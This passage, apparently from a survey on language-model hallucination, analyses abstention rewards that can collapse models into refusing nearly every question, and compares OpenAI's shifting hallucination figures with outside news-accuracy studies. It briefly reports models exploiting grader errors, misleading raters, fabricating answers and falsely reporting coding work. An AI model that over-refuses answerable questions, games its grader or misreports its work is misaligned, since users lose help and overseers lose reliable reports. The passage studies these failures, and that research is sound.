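A reward for abstention can make a model abstain too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with TruthRL's three-valued reward on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and the model abstained on 83.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when trained on only 64 examples at a time, soon abstained on every question.

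Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap," in which a model can learn to abstain from every question. Early in training, many groups of responses contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstentions earn above-average rewards in these groups, so training on them makes the model more cautious, even on questions it could learn to answer. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

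Their own reward depends on whether the model can find the answer at all:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response in the group is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response in the group is correct | does not occur | −1 | +1 |

They also begin with a stage in which half the training questions reward only correct answers, so that the model practises answering before it learns to be careful. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions:

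| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL produced more correct answers than the original model and less than a third as many wrong ones, but its share of correct answers was almost 14 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. It also discourages guessing less than TruthRL does. If the model writes eight responses and each has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one is correct, and an abstention is then penalized as much as a wrong answer. Under TruthRL's three fixed reward values, the same model should abstain unless its chance of being right exceeds 50%.

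Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They consider a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −*λ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *λ* is now the size of the penalty. The best policy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*), but training may not reach it.

Suppose *λ* is 1 and a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 training questions and a 10% chance on each of another 60. If it answers everything, it can expect to gain 36 points on the easy questions and lose 48 on the hard ones, for a total of −12. Answering only the easy questions would earn 36. But the model does not decide about each question separately, because the same parameters affect its behaviour on all of them. A general shift towards abstention moves the total from −12 towards 0, so training can reward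 that shift, and the rising average reward looks like progress to the developer even though the model also stops answering easy questions.

Che and colleagues show why the penalty for moving away from the original model may not pull a model back from near-total abstention. The effect of training on the decision to answer and the penalty's pull towards the original model are both proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the model answers. Both therefore weaken as the model approaches total abstention. At *a* = 50% the factor is 0.25, but at 0.1% it is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller.

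GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty the developer chose, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. If only one response in a group attempts an answer and gets it wrong, a penalty of 9 makes the spread nine times as large as a penalty of 1 would, so the two penalties have the same effect. The confidence threshold for answering then falls from the intended 90% to 50%.

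The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse did not occur in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It began to answer some of the questions again only after more than 6,000 steps.

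A model that knows most of the answers can therefore still abstain on nearly every question. This collapse does not always happen, and Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided it because its training questions, some of which came with retrieved documents, were easier for the model. Che and colleagues tested models from only one family and made them choose between answering and refusing with the first token, so their results may not apply to refusals in ordinary prose.

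*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this account. The experiments used multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying *r* for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / abstained |
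|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 7% | 60% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% | 56% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48% / 41% |

Before training, Granite answered about 45% of the questions correctly, and its abstentions jumped when the required confidence rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen answered about 65% correctly and never collapsed into abstaining. These percentages come from only about 100 test questions, so small differences mean little. On open mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and with a reward of −0.25 it ended up never abstaining.

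Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*r* = *α* · *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

The squared term is smallest on average when *c* matches the true chance of being right. Used alone, it would favor a model that is always wrong and reports 0, which gets a full 1, over a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, which averages 0.79. With *α* set to 2, the model that is sometimes right averages 1.39, while the one that is always wrong still gets 1. After training, a separate program withholds answers whose confidence is too low, much as in Moon's experiment. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions for which confidence was high enough to release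 an answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

### Other graders and other tasks

A model trained against an automated grader may learn to exploit errors the grader misses, as the models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters. One check is to grade the results with a different model. TruthRL used three graders, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, which marked 19.4%, 20.2% and 18.2% of the trained model's CRAG answers wrong. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three compared short answers with a reference, which is the easiest kind of grading.

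The grader used during training matters much more. When the same team replaced its language-model grader with a simple rule-based program, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions. Its net score was −3.6, so it gave no correct answers. The program probably rejected many correct answers for their wording, so attempting almost any question would have lowered the model's expected reward.

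For long answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues used a different grading model and a stricter standard in the final test than in training. In training, a claim passed unless a document contradicted it, so the model could have learned to invent details that the documents didn't mention. The final test counted any unsupported claim as an error, and the error rate still fell sharply. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also changed the grading models for their final test, but kept the same basic method of extracting claims and searching the web for evidence. They did no human checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer, so their results could still contain errors that this method tends to miss.

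The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. TruthRL's model was trained only on CRAG, yet its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Gao and colleagues found that the three-valued reward also did no harm on those problems. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, however, it cut Llama's correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4%, because the model abstained 28.1% of the time. KARL kept correct answers at 62.5% but removed fewer errors.

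TruthRL helped larger models less. With retrieved documents, it reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rate of wrong answers across four sets of questions fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

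## OpenAI's own figures from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Most experiments with factuality rewards used small open models. The best-known hallucination rates for the models that most people use come from the developers. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card that describes training and safety tests, and most of these cards have a section on hallucination. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company changed its test prompts and what it reported, so its figures do not form one continuous series.

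### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company tested its models on prompts meant to represent real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, as they can by default in ChatGPT. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for errors. The claim-level rate counts minor and major errors, but the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

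| | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5, which replaced o3, had a claim-level error rate 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.1 were wrong, while GPT-5 made 7.5, of which 0.3 were wrong. GPT-5 therefore made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response, but also about 0.5 fewer correct ones. The fast version did less well against GPT-4o, with 0.4 fewer wrong claims per response but 0.9 fewer correct ones. Some of its improvement may come from shorter answers.

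On SimpleQA, without search, the reasoning version got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from declining to answer more often. The much larger fall on ChatGPT prompts probably came from better searching and from leaving out doubtful claims. OpenAI had trained the model both to search effectively and to hallucinate less when it relied on memory.

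To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a program with web access can look up every claim. But 75% agreement seems too low for a random sample of GPT-5's claims. If the grader flagged 4.5% of the claims and disagreed with people on 25%, then people must have flagged at least 20.5% of the claims that the grader accepted as correct, measured as a share of the whole sample. The sample probably contained an unusual number of doubtful claims. OpenAI does not explain how it chose them, so the 75% figure cannot be used to calculate a margin of error for the published rates.

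The choice of prompts also matters. With the same model and search enabled, OpenAI found 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts but 1% or less on the public LongFact and FActScore prompts. Part of the gap may come from a difference in grading. For the public prompts, o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, looked them up in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

### From wrong claims to wrong responses

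OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, used a similar test, again with representative prompts and a grader with web access, but reported no new check of the grader against people. The results are in charts. Aigazine, a news site, gives the error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. The card's text states neither number, but it puts the model's rate below 1% with search in each of five domains, including law, finance and news, which fits the claim-level figure.

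The gap between the two rates is mostly what one would expect from responses that contain several claims. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being right. If the claims are independent of one another, the probability that all *n* claims in a response are right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

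With *p* at 0.8%, the formula gives 5.8% for responses with about 7.4 claims, close to the 7.5 claims per response in the GPT-5 results.

The same formula fits GPT-5's figures poorly. With *p* at 4.5% and 7.5 claims per response, it predicts that 29% of responses will contain an error, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. One reason is that the response-level rate leaves out minor errors. OpenAI does not publish the number of minor errors, so the size of this effect is unknown. The good fit for GPT-5.2 may therefore be a coincidence.

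Another reason is that errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get both the birthplace and the employer wrong, and one bad web page can supply several false figures. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses with ten claims each, and 80 of the 10,000 claims are wrong:

| Where the 80 wrong claims occur | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
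| One in each of 80 responses | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Independently, at random | 0.8% | about 7.7% |
| Ten in each of 8 responses | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Someone who reads a whole answer needs the response-level error rate, and can't calculate it from the claim-level rate without knowing how errors cluster within responses.

### Two sets of figures for one model

According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card also includes new figures for the older models. They differ greatly from those in GPT-5's own card:

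| | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, in its own card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, in the GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, in the GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, in the GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5's claim-level rate fell by three quarters and its response-level rate rose by half. A change in the prompts or the grader is a more likely cause than a change in GPT-5. For example, a grader that splits answers into smaller claims can lower the claim-level rate without affecting the response-level rate. GPT-5 itself may have changed, since OpenAI takes comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, but an improved model would not normally produce fewer wrong claims and more wrong responses.

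Within the GPT-5.2 card, the rate falls by about a quarter for claims and a fifth for responses, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Comparing the 4.5% in GPT-5's card with the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would instead suggest a fall of 82%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing disallowed-content scores across cards because the company's graders and datasets change, and the same caution applies here.

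The ranking of the models can also depend on whether they use search. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, repeats rates that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These appear to be rates without search, since the post adds that search lowers GPT-5.2's rate, and judging by their size, they seem to be percentages of responses. If so, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without search but worse with it.

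These rates do not include some hallucinations. In another test of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. With looser format requirements, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a conflict between following the format and abstaining. It reports this result under deception rather than in the hallucination section.

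### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section among its safety evaluations. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covered hallucination again, but with a different test. Instead of representative prompts, OpenAI used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, after removing personal details. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on cases where errors harm the user's experience.

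OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The 23% probably refers to a fall in the share of claims that were wrong. If GPT-5.4 had got 90% of its claims right, for example, a 23% increase in the share of correct claims would put GPT-5.5 above 100%.

OpenAI attributes the gap between the two improvements to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Under the independence formula, it would need to make about a quarter more claims to explain the gap. The user would then get more correct information, but each response would contain almost as many wrong claims as before (0.77 × 1.26 = 0.97).

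GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, followed in May. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The headline gives only the larger reduction, but the size of the reduction depended on the prompts.

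For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again used flagged conversations and reported both the share of responses with any factual error and how often the model repeats the specific error the user flagged. Suppose an earlier model gave the wrong opening date for a bridge and a user flagged it. If the new model gives the right date but names the wrong engineer, its response contains an error but does not repeat the flagged one. A model can also avoid repeating the error by leaving out the date, so a lower repeat rate does not necessarily mean the model has learned the fact.

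OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. The improvement was largest at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects these error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were especially likely to cause hallucinations.

### Why old failures can favour a new model

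The warning is about the size of the rates, but selecting conversations in which older models failed can also distort comparisons between old and new models.

Language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some of the flagged errors are bad luck. Suppose that users have 1,000 conversations with an old model and flag every error. A new model that is exactly as good then answers the flagged conversations:

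| | Conversations | Chance of an error | Old model's errors, all flagged | New model's expected errors on the flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 2% | 18 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 | 25.4 |

Both models have an error rate of 6.8% in ordinary use. In the flagged conversations, the old model made an error in every one and the new model makes an error in 37%, so the error rate appears to have fallen by almost two thirds. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. The 37% is still far above 6.8% because the flagged set contains mostly hard conversations.

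Rerunning the old model on the same conversations removes this effect, because it too would then make errors in about 37% of them. OpenAI probably did this, since the flagged responses came from "prior models" and it reports results for Sol. But rerunning the old model does not remove the errors it makes every time. Suppose the old and new models each always fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those questions are the same. Both have a true error rate of 10%. If the test consists of the old model's 100 failures, the old model gets all of them wrong however often it answers, while the new model gets 50 wrong, because the test leaves out the 50 questions that only the new model fails.

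The size of this bias towards Astra depends on which models produced the flagged responses. It could be large if many came from Sol, and should be smaller if they came from much older models, though Sol may still share more errors with those models than Astra does. The measure of repeated errors is especially prone to this bias because new kinds of mistakes can't raise it.

Flagged conversations do let developers detect progress with far fewer prompts. If a new model reduces errors from 5% to 4% of responses, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would find about 50 errors for the old model and 40 for the new one, a difference that can easily arise by chance. On 1,000 harder prompts, the same relative improvement might reduce errors from 400 to 320, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. OpenAI could keep this advantage and reduce the bias by including conversations that users of the new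 model flagged.

### The launch-day figures for GPT-6 Astra

The hallucination rate that drew most attention at Astra's launch came from the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which has a row for an "internal hallucination benchmark". On September 3, 2026, the day of the launch, the figures in that row changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, followed them through archived copies of the page:

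| Copy of the announcement (Eastern Time) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, when the article appeared | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had withdrawn and republished the page for reasons it said were unrelated to the test scores. A spokesperson told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. The company said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of how the available models perform. It did not explain why this rate fell and then returned to its original value.

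A few points of noise matter a lot when the rate is only 4.2%. The original figures imply that Astra's rate was 66% below Sol's, and the temporary ones imply 79%. The change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance if the test had 200 items, because it would mean only about four fewer errors. With 5,000 items, it would mean 110 fewer, so something other than chance must have caused it.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. They added that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores for its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads work on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal because the model version and test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what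 changed whenever they revise a score.

OpenAI notes in its announcement that the scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. For a rate where lower is better, this presumably means the lowest result. If the company tested five settings and published the best result, the published rate would tend to be lower than what a user gets from any one setting, especially when the results are noisy.

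The 4.2% probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, such as promising to send an email when it has no access to email, rather than errors about the world. OpenAI lists the figure under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that counts such claims. The figure also fits OpenAI's statement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its abilities in one evaluation, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%.

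The 4.2% error rate probably comes from the test of claims about abilities, although OpenAI does not explicitly connect the two. The rate would be surprisingly low for conversations selected because they cause hallucinations, given that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a major error in 5.8% of its responses to representative prompts. The figures also do not fit two related tests in the system card. Sol's rate was four times Astra's in a test of false reports about coding work, and ten times Astra's in a test of whether models admit that their search tool is broken. A false claim about a model's own abilities is still a hallucination, but a low rate of such claims is little help to someone who asks about a medicine or a court case.

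### How 4% and 51% can both be right

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting on AA-Omniscience, which does not allow search. Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it did not answer correctly, down from 92% for Sol, and accuracy rose by four percentage points.

The announcement does not give the models' accuracy, but an assumed value shows roughly what changed. If Sol answered 55% of the questions correctly, it got 92% of the other 45% wrong, or about 41% of all questions. Astra would have answered 59% correctly and got about 21% wrong. Wrong answers would have fallen by about 20 points, and additional correct answers could account for only four of those. The rest would have become abstentions or partly correct answers. Astra's gain therefore came mainly from guessing less often, though it also answered slightly more questions correctly.

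In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. The firm had changed the questions in October, so this result does not show that the newer model guesses more.

These rates do not contradict OpenAI's. If the 4.2% measures false claims about a model's abilities, the two tests measure different behaviour. Even tests of factual claims can give very different rates for the same model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 59% of the time when it lacks a fact, and otherwise abstains. If it knows or can find online 98% of the facts that everyday prompts request, it will get about 1.2% of all the requested facts wrong. On a hard test without search, it might lack 40% of the facts. It would then answer about 24% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be 59%.

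The low figure is more relevant to someone who asks ChatGPT about a well-documented subject with search switched on, and the high figure to someone who asks about an obscure subject without search. In the second case, the model will often give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

### The case for and against a developer's own tests

OpenAI can test its models on questions that people ask ChatGPT, which outside testers rarely see. The blog post *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* welcomed the factuality measure based on ChatGPT queries for this reason, but expressed surprise that OpenAI did not seem to use several levels of error checking. Private conversations are also good for testing because other developers cannot train their models on them. OpenAI can also run the tests before a release, with the same search tools that its users will have.

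The main objection is that nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. OpenAI chooses the prompts, the grader, the settings and the results to publish, and it benefits commercially from a low rate. This matters even if OpenAI has not manipulated anything. Over thirteen months, it moved from representative prompts to flagged ones, left the section out of one card, and published two very different sets of figures for GPT-5. Each change may have had a good reason, but together they prevent readers from following the error rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The tests also do not help people choose between companies, because the table in OpenAI's announcement leaves the hallucination benchmark blank for all four rival models.

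Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience use the same questions for every company's models, and their makers have less reason to favour any one company. But difficult questions answered without search are a poor sample of ordinary use, so these tests cannot replace measuring it.

OpenAI already has a method that could estimate how often its models make factual errors in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6, it took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and labelled the results automatically. In a test on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate differed from the rate in the model's real responses by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI used the method to estimate how often a model would produce disallowed content. Factual errors are harder to label, so the grader would need a better check against human judgments than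 the GPT-5 grader had. If OpenAI also kept the grader and the sample of conversations the same for several releases, readers could compare error rates from one model to the next.

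## Checks of answers to real questions

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT conversations as OpenAI can, but they can collect questions people ask and check the answers. Such checks have found serious errors in a larger share of answers than OpenAI reports. They often focus on fast-changing subjects, such as the news, and some count faults such as a missing source along with false statements.

### 271 journalists and 30 questions about the news

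In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study. The broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web.

The broadcasters worked in 14 languages and asked each assistant the same 30 core questions, which were based on audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The organizers chose topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not consider how difficult the questions were. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible" (NPR is a US public broadcaster). Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks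 during the test, so the assistants could reach more of the relevant reporting than usual.

The journalists graded 2,709 responses from May and June 2025 without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations.
- Sourcing: whether the cited sources support the claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether the response keeps the two apart.
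- Editorializing: whether the response adds a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain.
- Context: whether a non-expert learns enough to understand the answer.

Journalists rated each response on each criterion as having no problem, some problem or a significant problem. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's team then reviewed every problem its journalists had rated significant. This review could remove unfounded criticisms, but it was not designed to find errors that a journalist had overlooked.

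The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of responses, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. These categories overlap because a response can fail on several criteria. More than half of the responses with a significant problem had no significant inaccuracy.

The published counts also allow a comparison of the four assistants:

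| Responses with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations (share of responses that had any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of significant problems with general accuracy. It often misquoted people, which raised its combined rate of accuracy problems to about the level of the others. Its main fault was sourcing. In 42% of its responses it linked to no specific page, and in 54% it made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other websites.

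The EBU suspects that the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources may have caused this, because Gemini mentioned the broadcaster without linking to it. Few ordinary users would give such an instruction. Excluding Gemini, about 34% of responses had a significant problem and 18% had a significant sourcing problem.

The 31% figure for sourcing includes missing links, which are not hallucinations, as well as invented links and false claims that a broadcaster reported something, which are. The accuracy figure is closer to a hallucination rate. Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same response.

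The rate of significant problems depended heavily on the question. Not counting problems with sourcing, the journalists found them in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

### Later rounds and a Polish repeat

The BBC had run a smaller study on answers from December 2024, so its own results can be compared over about six months. The share of responses with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracies fell the most, from 46% to 25%. Copilot's also fell, but ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not.

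The two rounds also differed in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which may have made the second round look worse. But the second round's organizers had to finalize the questions further in advance, so that round probably included fewer developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

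Refusals fell from 3% of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international one. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, while their rate of giving false information nearly doubled.

In January 2026, the research organization Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a repeat of the study in Poland. The results were close to those from other countries, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the international study on a rolling basis.

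Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, ran a different news test and found at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, in about 30% of responses (*Introducing NewsBench*). The comparable figure from the EBU study is about 48%, the share of responses in which journalists found minor or significant problems with general accuracy. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the questions were also different, and Forum AI used AI judges, which matched the consensus of its experts 86% of the time.

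Forum AI's election results are also hard to compare between rounds, because the first round covered four chatbots and the second covered eight. In May 2026, nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. By the autumn the figure was nearly 40%, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*, which cites The Japan Times. Because the two rounds covered different numbers of chatbots, the increase does not show that any chatbot became less accurate.

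### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Most tests use each question once or a few times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the project's first report.

The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact prepared a benchmark answer for each question and published the questions and answers in an appendix. Its staff graded the responses by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

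Asking five models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers. These would be good evidence of how each model handles those questions but much weaker evidence of how it would handle others, so they are a poor basis for estimating a general hallucination rate.

Repeating the questions revealed errors that a single round could easily have missed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, describes several. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, some models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on September 15, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

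In another error, Gemini said on August 4 that 12,210 people had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to August 1, which was 14,526. Both numbers and the subtraction were correct, but the result still included the arrivals on August 1. Most of the models gave the right figure.

If a model answers a question correctly on 60 of 70 days, a person who asks the question once has a one in seven chance of getting a wrong answer. A test that asks it once will mark the model either fully right or fully wrong on that question. This luck mostly averages out over thousands of different questions, but it could noticeably change a model's score on a test with only 22.

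A model may answer the same question differently because the facts have changed, because a search has returned different pages, or because its output is partly random. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes an experiment that points to randomness. Researchers gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. In several cases it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

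Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the models used the same confident tone whether an answer was correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened. Variation between a model's answers to the same question is a useful warning of error. On SimpleQA, the answers that models repeated most often were more likely to be right. A user who asks only once can't see this variation or infer it from the tone.

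Several models also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. A grader whose reference covers only England could mark such an answer correct, although it would mislead a reader in Scotland. Full Fact nevertheless describes the results overall as mixed. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions.

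### Conversations that people really had

Search queries and civic questions are only a small part of what people ask chatbots. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, instead used real conversations from a public collection of one million conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023.

The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed unsafe, duplicate and incomplete ones. They grouped the rest by topic and dropped requests for stories and code, which are hard to grade objectively. From the remaining 25,600 conversations they took 400 typical ones, with more from the larger topics. Three annotators each labelled the first 200. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.59), and the lead annotator settled the disputes. One annotator labelled the other 200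 alone.

Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) had what the researchers call a hallucination. Their definition includes three kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with known facts | 157 | 19.6% |
| Conflicts with the user's request | 85 | 10.6% |
| Contradicts itself or the earlier conversation | 9 | 1.1% |

A response can conflict with the request without containing anything false. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The 19.6% figure is therefore closer to the share of responses that contain a false statement.

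The errors also clustered within conversations. Both responses had a hallucination in 88 conversations, compared with about 39 expected if errors were independent. A difficult subject could cause both errors, or the first error could lead to the second. Fan and colleagues partly confirmed the latter explanation for false references in HalluHard.

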